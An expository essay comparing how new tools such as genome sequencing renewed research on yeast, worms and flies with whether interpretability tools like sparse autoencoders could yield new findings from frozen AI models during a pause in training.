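# How New Tools Renewed Research on Model Organisms, and Whether They Could Do the Same for Frozen AI Models

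## Model organisms, frozen AI models and the question

A model organism is a species that many laboratories study intensively because it is easy to keep and breed, in the hope that what they find will hold for other species too. Baker's yeast, the fruit fly and a worm one millimetre long have been model organisms for decades. Biologists still make discoveries in them, often with techniques that did not exist when laboratories first began studying them. A frozen AI model is a trained model whose internal numbers no longer change. Researchers have begun to re-examine some of these models with newer tools, but how similar they are to model organisms is an open question.

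### The organisms

In 2011, Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, who study how the life sciences work, proposed defining model organisms as non-human species that researchers study extensively to understand a range of biological phenomena, hoping that the results will apply to other organisms, especially more complex ones. The hosts of the Big Biology podcast episode *Life in the lab* call this definition broadly accepted. The practice is older than the term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the term spread in the 1990s with the first genome projects, and the US National Institutes of Health made it official in 2000 with a list that ran from the mouse to baker's yeast. The category's boundaries are loose, since the list left out the bacterium *E. coli*, probably the best understood organism on the planet.

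In *Non-model model organisms* (2017), by Russell, Theriot and colleagues, the cell biologist Wallace Marshall describes how the meaning of "model organism" shifted. The term first meant an organism that happened to be convenient for studying some general question. Researchers drawn by that convenience built databases, strain collections and methods, and in time many people came to use the term for any organism with a wealth of such tools. Convenience explains why a laboratory starts working with a worm. It can hardly explain a run of new results forty years later, since the worm breeds no faster than it did, but researchers now have more tools for studying it.

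*Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) is a gut bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre long. The German paediatrician Theodor Escherich discovered it in 1884 while studying infants' digestion. Blount (2015), in *The unexhausted potential of E. coli*, attributes its rise as a model organism to how easy it is to find and handle. Almost everyone carries harmless strains that grow fast on many nutrients, and teaching collections already stocked it when early twentieth-century microbiologists were looking for an organism to study. Biologists later used it to work out the genetic code.

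Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, is also a single cell, but it has a nucleus and other internal compartments like those of human cells. It doubles in about 90 minutes in a rich medium, according to *Yeast as a Model to Understand Actin-Mediated Cellular Functions in Mammals*. It has around 6,000 genes, compared with about 20,000 in humans, and many human genes can still replace their yeast counterparts after a billion years of separate evolution. Zieniuk, Wierzchowska and colleagues (2026), in *Yeast as a Model for Human Disease*, describe experiments that tried to replace 414 essential yeast genes with their human counterparts and succeeded in 47% of cases.

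The worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, or *C. elegans*. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, chose it in the 1960s to study development and the nervous system. It is transparent, it grows from egg to egg-laying adult in three days, and most individuals fertilise themselves, so one worm can found a population. An adult of this self-fertilising form has 302 nerve cells. Laboratories can also freeze worms for years and revive them when needed (Corsi, Wightman and Chalfie, 2015, *A Transparent Window into Biology*).

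Thomas Hunt Morgan had taken up the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, half a century earlier. *Developmental genetics with model organisms* (Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard, 2022) describes how he could raise flies in half-pint milk bottles, feed them bananas and have a new generation every 10 to 14 days. His stocks soon produced a male with white eyes instead of dark red, and many more unusual flies followed. The zebrafish came last. George Streisinger, in Oregon, wanted to do for a vertebrate what Brenner was doing for a worm, and zebrafish breed readily, reproduce within about three months and have almost completely transparent embryos.

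### Genes, mutants and two ways of doing genetics

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring, and most genes carry the instructions for a protein. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and they do much of a cell's work. Some are building material, and others drive chemical reactions or carry signals. To make a protein, the cell copies the gene into a molecule called messenger RNA, then builds the protein from that copy. Biologists call this process gene expression. Different types of cells express different genes, and express them more or less strongly, although nearly all the cells of an animal carry the same genome, or full set of DNA.

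A mutation is a change in the DNA sequence, and a mutant is an organism that carries one. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* defines a phenotype as an individual's observable traits, such as height or eye colour, and adds that both genes and surroundings shape it.

The worm's outer coat, for instance, contains a lot of collagen, a protein. Mutations in collagen genes can make worms short but normal in width, which researchers call "dumpy". In forward genetics, a researcher exposes worms to a chemical that damages DNA, looks for dumpy worms among their grandchildren, and then searches for the gene responsible, without needing to suspect collagen beforehand. Reverse genetics starts from the collagen gene. The researcher disables or alters it and looks at the effect on the worm. An organism with a deliberately inactivated gene is called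 a knockout.

In a screen, researchers test many mutants or many genes for one kind of effect. Brenner published the first one in *C. elegans* in 1974, with several hundred mutants in about 100 genes. Most of the worms moved badly, rolled, had blisters, or were dumpy or small. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard explain that the method is appealing because a mutation removes one component from a complex system and leaves everything else intact, whereas surgery on an embryo usually disturbs much more than intended.

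### What is inside a frozen model

An artificial neural network consists of layers of many simple units called neurons, after the cells, though the resemblance is slight. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes on the total. In many networks, it replaces a negative total with zero before passing it on. If the inputs are 3 and 1 and the weights are 2 and −1, the total is 5, which is the neuron's activation for that input. The activation changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed.

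To train a network, a program repeatedly runs it on examples, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The model is frozen once training ends and its weights stop changing. Anyone who has the file can then copy the model exactly, run it on any input and read every activation. That is far more access than a biologist has to a worm, but it is difficult to work out what the numbers mean.

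Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets causal explanation as the goal and describes the interventions that test for it. Ablation switches a component off, and is the field's closest equivalent to a gene knockout. If the behaviour survives when a supposedly essential component is off, that counts against the explanation, unless another component has compensated. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it took on a different input. Researchers hope to find circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting an opening bracket and later making a closing one more likely.

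### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so the obvious first step of asking what each neuron responds to often fails. The usual explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. According to *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026), overlapping might work because any one input contains only a few of the many concepts a network has learned, so the overlaps seldom cause interference. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons with a single meaning occur in the same layers as polysemantic ones, and suggests that the single-meaning neurons may hold the most important or most frequent concepts.

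Suppose a layer has four neurons, which form six different pairs, and training has given each of six concepts its own pair. Dogs use neurons 1 and 2, law uses 1 and 3, French uses 1 and 4, and so on. The network reads a sentence about a lawsuit over a dog, with dogs present at strength 3 and law at strength 1. Dogs add 3 to neurons 1 and 2, and law adds 1 to neurons 1 and 3, so the four activations are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Someone looking only at neuron 1 could not tell whether the sentence was about dogs, law or French.

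A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The dictionary in this example has six entries. For each entry, the autoencoder adds the activations of that entry's two neurons, subtracts those of the other two, halves the result and replaces negative results with zero.

| Feature | Its neurons | Calculation | Value |
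|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 and 2 | (4 + 3 − 1 − 0) / 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Law | 1 and 3 | (4 + 1 − 3 − 0) / 2 = 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 and 4 | (4 + 0 − 3 − 1) / 2 = 0 | 0 |
| Music | 2 and 3 | (3 + 1 − 4 − 0) / 2 = 0 | 0 |
| Chess | 2 and 4 | (3 + 0 − 4 − 1) / 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 and 4 | (1 + 0 − 4 − 3) / 2 = −3 | 0 |

Two features are active, at the right strengths. Combining dogs at 3 with law at 1 gives activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0 again, so the translation has lost nothing. The translation fails when an input combines two concepts that have no neuron in common. Dogs and rain at strength 1 each give activations of 1, 1, 1 and 1, as do law and chess, and French and music. The activations are the same for all three pairs, so they can't show which pair was present, and all six features come out at zero. Superposition is worthwhile only if such collisions are rare.

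A real sparse autoencoder learns its rule through training, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. The reconstruction is only approximate. The dictionary entries have no names, so a person or another AI model looks at which inputs activate an entry and proposes a label. A plausible label is weak evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports in its title that automatic scores for such labels fail to separate trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from random ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the features as candidates that still need a causal test. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) is more sceptical, and describes circuits extracted with these tools as approximations of the original model that leave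 its underlying computation unexplained.

### The same weights or new ones

A researcher who returns to an old model can leave its trained weights unchanged and apply a new tool, or can retrain or alter the model to make it easier to study. Only the first approach tests whether there was more to learn from the existing model.

A frozen model remains the same model as long as its weights don't change. Training a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations leaves the weights unchanged, and so does ablation, which overrides activations only during a run. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, produces different weights. So does repeating the original training from another random starting point, even if the resulting model has the same name.

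Researchers train some networks only to study them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents one as a controlled testbed for interpretability, and Elhage and colleagues worked out their account of superposition on toy networks. AI researchers call such networks model organisms too, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) uses the term for those same toy networks. The work on them led to sparse autoencoders, but it is evidence for the value of training new small networks, not of going back to old ones.

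Biologists rarely have to draw this line, because their material changes all the time. Mutants are altered organisms by definition, and even a standard strain drifts. The *E. coli* strain K-12 came from a diphtheria patient in 1922 and spent decades on agar plates before laboratories began to freeze it. According to *Laboratory strains of Escherichia coli K-12*, it has since picked up various genetic changes and lost the ability to make many of its surface structures. Worm researchers freeze their mutants partly to prevent such changes. A file of weights does not drift, so an old experiment on it can be repeated exactly. But a frozen model will also never produce a spontaneous mutant like the white-eyed fly. Any variation has to come from the inputs or from somebody's intervention.

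### The question

People disagree about whether to pause the training of more capable AI models, partly because they disagree about how much researchers could still learn during a pause. If that training stopped for a while, would researchers keep learning new things from existing models, as they did from worms and yeast?

The history of biology does not guarantee that new tools will renew research on frozen AI models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, who observed that model organisms can outlast entire research programmes. The best-known model organisms are the ones that lasted, but Rheinberger also studied the flour moth *Ephestia*, once a laboratory animal, on which research did not last as long as work on the fruit fly.

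Neural networks also may not qualify as model organisms at all. Animals share ancestors, which gives biologists a reason to expect that a finding in one will hold in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hardalupas argued in 2021 that neural networks lack any such basis for generalising. On this view they are closer to Krogh organisms, species that suit one particular problem, like the squid whose very large nerve fibre made electrical recording easier. But Hardalupas was writing about networks as stand-ins for animals and people. A frozen language model would mostly stand in for other language models, with which it shares design and training data. Researchers can test whether those similarities are enough for findings to carry over by looking for the same features and circuits in a second model.

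## What it means for a tool to reopen an organism

A new tool reopens an organism when it lets researchers answer questions about a well-studied species that nobody could answer in that species before. The species must already be well studied because the first tools used on a new animal start research on it. The tool must also be necessary, so a discovery doesn't count if older methods would have given the same answer. A burst is a cluster of discoveries that depend on the tool, made in the years after it arrives.

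Almost any experiment is possible with unlimited people and time, so "could have answered" needs a practical test. One is to imagine telling a good laboratory, in the year before the tool arrived, exactly which question to ask, and to consider whether its members could have found the answer with the methods and money then available. The test supplies the question because a laboratory that would then have succeeded had lacked the idea rather than the tool.

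### Four things that resemble reopening

Many new tools mostly speed up old experiments. *Whole genome sequencing facilitates intragenic variant interpretation following modifier screening* describes a worm screen for mutations that cancel out the effect of an earlier mutation. Researchers used to sort such mutations by mapping them and crossing strains, which was so laborious that many laboratories kept their screens small. This team sequenced the full DNA of every strain it recovered, so it could search more than a million genomes. A laboratory without sequencing could have run the same screen on a smaller scale, so most of the gain was speed. One strain is a partial exception, because its original mutation seemed to have been reversed, and with older methods the team might have discarded the strain as contamination.

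A new idea can also start a run of discoveries made with old equipment. The papers' methods sections are a good place to check for this, because if every technique in them is old, a new tool can't be the reason for the results.

Applying existing methods to a new species is also different from reopening an old one. *From nematode to Nobel* (Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Brenner wanted an animal on which he could use the analytic methods of microbial genetics, and chose the worm because it had a simpler anatomy and a faster life cycle than the fly. To tell the two cases apart, a reader can ask whether the old tool would have given the answer on the new species, or the new tool on the old species.

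A tool can also become fashionable and appear in many papers without adding much knowledge. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) used a machine-learning classifier to sort more than 3 million articles, and found that the share whose main contribution was a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. Neither this rise nor the growth in papers that mention fluorescent proteins shows how many findings depended on the new methods, because both are based on counts of papers. For a single paper, it helps to ask what the researchers learned about the organism, regardless of which tool they used.

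### Exhausted, or exhausted for one tool

Geneticists can estimate what fraction of genes a screen has missed. Suppose that mutations hit genes at random, that every gene is equally likely to be hit, and that a screen has produced an average of m mutants per gene. If there are N genes, a single mutation misses a particular gene with probability 1 − 1/N. All mN mutations miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^(mN), which is very close to e^(−m) when N is large. The screen has therefore missed about 37% of the genes at m = 1, 14% at m = 2, and 5% at m = 3. Each further unit of m takes as much work as the last but finds fewer new genes.

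A screen of a bacterium that builds magnetic particles produced 26 mutants in 10 genes, or 2.6 per gene. *A Genetic Strategy for Probing the Functional Diversity of Magnetosome Formation* estimates that the screen missed 7.4% of the target genes. This is a little low, because the average of 2.6 leaves out genes with no mutants. Including them lowers the average to about 2.35 and raises the missed share to about 9.5%.

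In fruit flies, researchers have screened the X chromosome, one of the long DNA molecules that carry the genes, for mutations that disrupt meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. *A Germline Clone Screen on the X Chromosome Reveals Novel Meiotic Mutants* (Collins, Callicoat and colleagues, 2012) describes the fourth such screen and estimates how close the four together had come to finding all the relevant genes. One gene, *mei-218*, accounted for 13 of the 33 mutants, so the paper gives the estimate with and without it.

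| Mutants counted | Mutants | Genes | m | Estimated share of genes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three screens | 19 | 9 | 2.1 | 87.9% |
| All four screens | 33 | 11 | 3.0 | 95.0% |
| First three, without *mei-218* | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 77.7% |
| All four, without *mei-218* | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 86.5% |

Those last few percentage points took a great deal of work. The first screen, in 1972, covered 209 chromosomes and found six genes, while the fourth covered 121,048 and found two new ones. The comparison is rough because the designs differed, but anyone judging by this experiment alone would have thought research on the fly was nearly finished.

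The formula assumes that all genes are equally easy to hit, and *mei-218* also shows that they are not. *Simulation and estimation of gene number in a biological pathway* tests the assumption on a pathway in mouse cells with 22 known essential genes. A screen had produced 115 mutants, an average of 5.2 per gene. At that rate, the formula predicts that the screen would almost certainly find all 22 genes, but it missed two. Simulations fitted the results better when longer genes received proportionally more mutations, and they suggested that finding all 22 would take about 400 mutants.

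All of this applies only to genes that the screen could find in principle. The worm gene *csp-1* helps to kill certain cells during development, but worms that lack it have no detectable defect in cell death. *Both the Caspase CSP-1 and a Caspase-Independent Pathway Promote Programmed Cell Death* reports that the effect of losing *csp-1* appears only in worms with an already weakened copy of a related gene, *ced-3*. An ordinary screen for surviving cells would therefore miss *csp-1* whether m was 3 or 300. The complete yeast genome later showed that yeast geneticists had also missed many genes in their mutant hunts. Other genes are missed because losing them kills the animal or makes it sterile before anyone can examine the trait.

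Researchers can therefore miss a gene through bad luck, which they can fix by collecting more mutants, or because their method could never detect it. A faster version of the same method raises m, while a tool that reopens the organism gives access to genes that researchers could not have found by raising m. The fly estimate of 95% covers only genes within reach of those screens, so it is evidence that the screens are nearly exhausted but hardly any evidence that the fly is. Good evidence that an organism itself is exhausted would be that researchers had applied several quite different new tools to it and found very little.

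### Tools or ideas

Brenner is also the source of a much-quoted remark that scientific progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". In *Life sentences*, Brenner (2002) traces it to a talk he gave in Basel on 20 March 1980, which *Nature* reported on 5 June. In his notes for the talk, he described the "interplay" of the three, in order of "decreasing importance", but the printed version left out both phrases. The original claim is milder, since "interplay" suggests that techniques achieve little alone. In the same talk, Brenner worried that young biologists were starting to feel that resources and logistics counted for more than ingenuity.

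The physicist Freeman Dyson framed the disagreement around two historians of science. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is about changes of paradigm, the theories and assumptions that a field shares, while Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) is about instruments. According to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, Dyson thought that tools drive revolutions at least as much as ideas do. He once counted about twenty revolutions driven by tools in the past 500 years and seven driven by concepts, including those of Copernicus, Darwin and quantum mechanics, though the count depends on what qualifies as a revolution. In a passage that *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) reproduces, he calls both historians' pictures true but incomplete and says they differ largely in emphasis.

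Alexander Krauss, who studies how science works, examined all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022 in *Discovery tools* (2026), and classed 149 of them as methods or tools. Ten tools, including the electron microscope, the centrifuge and X-ray diffraction, each led to at least four later prize-winning discoveries. He had earlier reported in *Redefining the scientific method* (2024) that every major discovery required sophisticated methods or instruments, while 17% of discoveries since 1900 involved no test of a hypothesis.

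These results support the tool-led view less strongly than they first appear to. Both studies cover only discoveries. Even if every discovery used sophisticated tools, most research that discovered nothing may have used them too, in which case the tools would not explain the difference. The Nobel study also counts a method as "new" if it was recent and researchers were applying it to that problem for the first time. This standard is generous because it includes any recent technique borrowed from a neighbouring field. The data do establish that a few general tools were useful for many discoveries that the tools' inventors could not have had in mind.

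The best argument for the importance of ideas starts from data that nobody could use. *A New Biology for the 21st Century*, a report by the US National Academies, points out that before physicists discovered the electron in 1897, scientists had gathered more and more measurements without a framework to make sense of them. The discovery made those same measurements useful. The report also names natural selection and relativity as conceptual advances that sped up science, and warns that new technologies do not guarantee any acceleration. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi went further, describing discovery as "seeing what everybody has seen and thinking what nobody has thought". Krauss replies that Szent-Györgyi isolated vitamin C using a recently invented centrifuge and new chemical tests. But other biochemists could have used the same equipment, and a widely available tool can't explain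 why one laboratory makes a discovery and another does not.

The tool may still explain why the discovery came in one decade and not earlier, and saying that a tool reopened an organism is a claim about timing. The claim requires that the tool was necessary, but an idea may have been just as necessary. The two are hard to separate in practice, as the research on how cells die in the worm shows.

### The worm's cell-death genes

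This research began without DNA sequencing or the glowing protein GFP, and long before biologists could silence genes with RNA interference, edit them with CRISPR or measure gene activity in single cells. When Robert Horvitz joined Brenner's group in Cambridge in 1974, his colleague John Sulston was already placing newly hatched worms on a microscope slide with a dab of bacteria to eat and watching their cells divide. Sulston used Nomarski optics, which add contrast to transparent specimens, to see single cells inside a living animal. Over several years, Sulston, Horvitz and others followed every cell from the fertilised egg to the adult. Horvitz (2002), in *Worms, Life and Death*, compares watching the embryo to keeping an eye on each grape in a bowl of hundreds, all moving.

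The self-fertilising form of the worm makes 1,090 body cells, and 131 of them die, the same ones in every individual. Sulston told The Scientist in *Programmed to Die* that he had not expected to be able to see this. Biologists had long known that some cells die as an animal develops. Horvitz's contribution was to treat death as one of the fates a cell can have, like becoming a muscle cell. If death was a fate, genes should control it, and a genetic screen might find them.

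His laboratory at MIT began looking for mutants that affected cell death soon after he arrived in 1978. Neighbouring cells quickly engulf dying cells, so almost none are visible at any moment. The researchers therefore worked with a mutant called *nuc-1*, in which the DNA of dead cells remains and can be stained. They had to kill a worm to stain it, so they kept living relatives of every worm they examined. This search found no mutants specific to cell death. Then Edward Hedgecock, at Cambridge, sent them a mutant he had not yet published, *ced-1*, in which dead cells stay visible in living worms. Hilary Ellis, a graduate student, exposed *ced-1* worms to a mutagen and searched their descendants for an animal with no dead cells. She found one with a mutation in a gene the laboratory named *ced-3*. Essentially all 131 cells survive without a working *ced-3*, which showed that cell death was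 an active process that required a particular gene.

The lineage tracing did not reopen the worm, which was still a new laboratory animal. Nomarski optics suited it because it was transparent. The search for death genes started from an idea. The *ced-1* strain is harder to classify. The same laboratory had tried to answer the same question without it and failed, which is about as close as we can get to a real year-before test. Yet the advantage Horvitz describes is efficiency, and a vastly larger *nuc-1* screen might also have found *ced-3*. It seems fair to call this reopening on a small scale, because the gain in speed turned a failed search into a successful one. But the new tool was itself a mutant worm, and it came from the ordinary genetics that researchers were already doing. If GFP or CRISPR had arrived just before these discoveries, anyone simply counting results before and after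 would have credited it with them.

DNA sequencing came later, and its contribution is easier to judge. The mutants had shown that *ced-3* was needed for cells to die, but not what its protein did. Horvitz's students Junying Yuan and Shai Shaham worked out the gene's sequence and compared it with those in public databases, but found no match. Shaham repeated the search every day or two for nearly two years, until on 27 April 1992 he found a similar human protein, an enzyme that cuts other proteins. Two drug companies had purified it while researching inflammation. Two months before Shaham's discovery, another student, Michael Hengartner, had found that *ced-9*, a gene that protects worm cells from death, resembles the human cancer gene *Bcl-2*. Together the matches suggested how *ced-3* kills cells, and that human cells die in a similar way. In 1991 the laboratory already had the *ced-3*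 sequence and wanted to know what the protein did, but it could not have found the match because the human enzyme was not yet in the database.

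## DNA sequencing: a complete list of genes

Shaham could compare *ced-3* with a human protein because biologists had learned to read DNA in the 1970s. For most of the next twenty years they read one gene at a time, usually one that somebody had already found through a mutant. In the 1990s large teams began to read whole chromosomes and then whole genomes, starting with the species geneticists knew best.

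### Reading the letters

DNA consists of two strands, each a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A always pairs with T on the opposite strand, and C with G, so the sequence of one strand determines the other. Cells copy DNA with an enzyme that moves along a single strand and adds the matching letters one by one.

Chain-termination sequencing, which Frederick Sanger's laboratory in Cambridge published in 1977, uses the same kind of enzyme. The researcher puts many copies of one strand into a tube with the enzyme, a supply of all four letters, and a primer, a short piece of DNA from which copying starts. A small share of one letter, say A, is in an altered form to which no further letter can attach. When the enzyme adds an altered A, that copy stops growing. Most of the As are normal, so copies stop at different places, and the tube comes to contain fragments ending at every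 A in the sequence. The researcher prepares three more tubes in the same way for C, G and T.

An electric current then pulls the fragments through a gel. Short fragments travel further, and the gel can separate two fragments that differ by a single letter. Suppose the new strand reads GATCCA after the primer. The A tube then contains fragments of 2 and 6 letters, the C tube 4 and 5, the G tube 1, and the T tube 3. Listing the tube each fragment came from, from shortest to longest, gives G, A, T, C, C, A.

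At first researchers made the fragments visible with a radioactive label and read the gels by eye. Later they attached a different coloured dye to each of the four altered letters, so a machine could read all four from one tube. The team that sequenced *E. coli* switched to dyes partway through. Blattner, Plunkett and colleagues report in *The Complete Genome Sequence of Escherichia coli K-12* that the dyes were faster and cheaper, and removed an artefact that had distorted the gels for practically every gene.

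### From fragments to genes

A gel can resolve only several hundred letters at a time, and even a small yeast chromosome has more than 300,000. Researchers therefore break many copies of the DNA at random places, read the pieces, and use software to find pieces whose ends overlap. From GATCCATG, CATGTTAC and TTACGGA, for example, the software would assemble GATCCATGTTACGGA. Real overlaps have to be much longer, because any four-letter sequence will turn up in many places by chance.

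Random reading leaves gaps for the same reason that a random screen misses genes. If the reads cover each letter c times on average, they miss about e^(−c) of the letters. Blattner and colleagues began with four- to fivefold coverage, which would leave 0.7% to 1.8% of the letters unread. More random reads would have closed the gaps slowly, so the team read selected pieces again from the other end, then placed new primers next to the remaining gaps.

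The next step is to find the genes. A cell reads a gene's messenger RNA three letters at a time. Of the 64 possible triplets, or codons, 61 specify an amino acid and three mark the end of the protein. An open reading frame begins with the usual start codon, ATG in DNA, and continues for a long way without a stop. Software has to read each sequence in six ways, since reading can begin at the first, second or third letter of either strand. The yeast project looked for an ATG followed by at least 99 more codons before a stop, a working definition that Bussey, Storms and colleagues repeat in *The nucleotide sequence of Saccharomyces cerevisiae chromosome XVI*.

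If the letters were random and equally common, a run that long would follow a given ATG with probability (61/64)^99, or about 0.9%. Most of the long runs in yeast are therefore likely to be genes, but a chromosome contains thousands of ATGs, so a few will occur by chance. Feldmann, Aigle and colleagues (1994) found 410 open reading frames on chromosome II and classed 38 as questionable, because they either were short and used an unusual mix of codons or overlapped a more convincing candidate. The cutoff also excludes very short genes, such as a working yeast gene with only 62 codons.

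Animal genes are harder to recognise because introns interrupt most of them. The cell cuts these stretches out of the RNA before it makes the protein. The worm project predicted introns by computer and compared the predictions with messenger RNA that other researchers had sequenced. *Genome Sequence of the Nematode C. elegans* (C. elegans Sequencing Consortium, 1998) reports that 92% of the predictions matched exactly. The software was worse at finding where genes begin and end, and it sometimes merged two neighbouring genes or split one in two.

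### Yeast chromosome III

Geneticists had been looking for yeast mutants for about forty years when the sequencing began, and their map of the genome had 769 entries. Oliver (2022), in *From Petri Plates to Petri Nets, a revolution in yeast biology*, recalls talk that the map was saturated for some functions, such as DNA repair. Oliver led the paper on the first chromosome from any organism to be completely sequenced. The 35 laboratories involved did most of the work by hand, with automated machines producing only 7% of the sequence.

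The laboratories that sequenced yeast chromosome III also disrupted, or knocked out, some of the new genes. *The complete DNA sequence of yeast chromosome III* (1992) gives the following counts.

| Open reading frames | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All on the chromosome | 182 | 100% |
| Matching a known gene | 37 | 20% |
| Resembling another database sequence | 29 | 16% |
| Neither | 116 | 64% |
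| **New ones disrupted** | **55** | **100%** |
| Essential for life | 3 | 5% |
| **Non-essential ones tested further** | **42** | **100%** |
| Some effect on the yeast | 14 | 33% |
| No overt effect | 28 | 67% |

Four-fifths of the genes were new, and the disruptions help explain why. Of the 45 new genes with a complete result, 28 (62%) could be disrupted without any effect that the laboratories could see. A yeast colony with one of these mutations would have looked normal to someone hunting for mutants, so examining more mutants would not have revealed these genes.

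The other 17 genes need a different explanation, since breaking them did have an effect. Three were essential, so geneticists could have found them only through milder mutations, such as those that do harm only when the yeast is warm. Breaking the remaining 14 may have had effects too slight to notice among thousands of colonies, though much easier to see when comparing one altered strain with its parent. Some of these genes might have turned up in a larger or better-designed screen.

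The figure of 28 may also be too high, because a gene that has no effect in one set of tests may have one in another. The biologist Piotr Slonimski, who coordinated the work on gene function, made this point in Down To Earth's *Yeast genes spring surprise on scientists* (1992). It is hard to decide what conditions to test for a completely unknown gene, and no list of tests can cover everything.

Sequencing was already fifteen years old by then, and the project was a faster way to do it than one gene at a time. But researchers had usually needed a mutant or a purified protein to identify which gene to sequence. A laboratory in 1985 looking for genes with no visible mutants would have had to read the DNA without such a guide. Research reopened when sequencing was cheap enough, and there were enough laboratories, to read the whole genome.

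### The other chromosomes and genomes

Chromosome III was a small sample, about 2% of the yeast genome, but the larger chromosomes gave a similar result. The three papers define their categories slightly differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Chromosome | Length in letters | Open reading frames | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III (1992) | 315,000 | 182 | 20% matched a known gene | 64% had no match or similarity |
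| II (1994) | 807,188 | 410 | 30% had a known function | 37–45% had no predictable function |
| XVI (1997) | 948,061 | 487 | 33% identified before the sequence was complete | 48% had no known function |

The unknown share is lower on the later chromosomes partly because the databases kept growing, so each new gene could be compared with more sequences. The 33% for chromosome XVI also includes some genes that researchers studied only after the sequencing project had found them. Bussey and colleagues count 73 genes on this chromosome before systematic sequencing began, or 15% of the final number.

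One of the new genes on chromosome XVI appeared to encode histone H1, a protein that helps to pack DNA in plants and animals. Biologists had thought yeast did not have this protein, and yeast can grow without it. Researchers had by then disrupted 117 genes on chromosome XVI and found that 36 of them, or 31%, were essential, compared with 5% of the new genes on chromosome III. The percentage was most likely higher because the 117 included many genes already known from mutants, and searches for mutants tend to find genes whose loss does obvious damage.

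The complete yeast genome, finished in 1996, contained about 6,200 probable genes, eight times as many as were on the old map. Researchers could attribute a function to only about 40% of them.

*E. coli* followed in 1997, with 4,288 protein-coding genes in 4,639,221 pairs of letters. Blattner and colleagues could not attribute a function to 38% of the genes, even though the bacterium was already well understood. The count has been fairly stable. *A functional update of the Escherichia coli K-12 genome* (Serres, Gopal and colleagues, 2001) lists 4,285 proteins.

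In 1998 *C. elegans* became the first animal with a sequenced genome. The consortium that sequenced it predicted 19,099 protein-coding genes in 97 million letters of DNA, about three times as many genes as in yeast and far more than the number of essential genes that geneticists had estimated from mutants. About 42% of the predicted proteins resembled proteins from outside the nematodes, the worm's own group. Another 34% resembled only other nematode proteins, few of which anyone had studied. The most common type was a receptor for detecting chemicals. The worm has around 650 of these, more than twice its number of nerve cells.

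### A peculiar worm gene becomes a common one

Sequence data can also change how researchers interpret an old discovery. Certain mutations in the worm gene *lin-4* disrupt the timing of development, so juvenile and adult features appear in the same animal. In 1993 Victor Ambros's laboratory reported that *lin-4* produces an RNA about 22 letters long instead of a protein. This RNA partly matches the messenger RNA of another timing gene, *lin-14*. Gary Ruvkun's laboratory showed that the small RNA pairs with this messenger RNA and reduces how much protein the cell makes from it.

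Nobody knew of another gene like *lin-4*. For about six years, according to Ambros and colleagues, it was unclear whether the gene was unique to the worm or one example of something widespread. The 1998 genome paper mentions *lin-4* only in a list of RNA genes that occur once in the genome.

The answer came from a second timing gene, *let-7*, which also makes a tiny RNA. In 1999 researchers found that the RNA's sequence is identical in animals as distantly related as worms, flies and humans. Such a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 4^21, or about 4.4 trillion, possible sequences of 21 letters, and the two strands of the human genome have about 6 billion places where one could occur. If the genome were random, the probability of finding a particular sequence in it would be about one in 700. A sequence that has stayed the same for hundreds of millions of years probably does something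 that animals can't easily do without.

Other laboratories then sequenced short RNAs from cells and located them in the genome. They soon found hundreds of these RNAs, now called microRNAs, including many in humans. *Lin-4* was the first known member of a large class of genes that control other genes. Ambros and Ruvkun received the 2024 Nobel Prize for discovering microRNAs.

Sequencing deserves only part of the credit, because both *lin-4* and *let-7* were discovered through mutants. Ambros and colleagues explain that it was lucky the search was done in worms. The mutants lack a vulva and can't lay eggs, but they still reproduce because the worm fertilises itself and the young hatch inside the mother, killing her. In most animals, a mutant with such defects would have left no descendants to study.

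The gene lists would not have led anyone to microRNAs. A run of 21 letters is only seven codons long, so software that looks for runs of a hundred codons misses it. *Let-7* was in the worm sequence in 1998, but only a mutant showed that those letters mattered. Sequencing made it possible to compare species. A laboratory that suspected in 1993 that such genes were widespread could not have searched the fly or human genome for them, because neither was available.

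### Genes without functions

Researchers with a complete list of genes know what to disrupt next, but not what the genes do. In 1996, 145 European laboratories began studying 1,000 yeast genes whose functions were unknown. They deleted the genes one at a time and ran increasingly specific tests on each resulting strain. A larger international project later deleted every predicted protein-coding gene and gave each strain its own short DNA "bar code", so that researchers could grow thousands of strains together and measure which ones grew more slowly. About 19% of the genes were essential under ordinary laboratory conditions.

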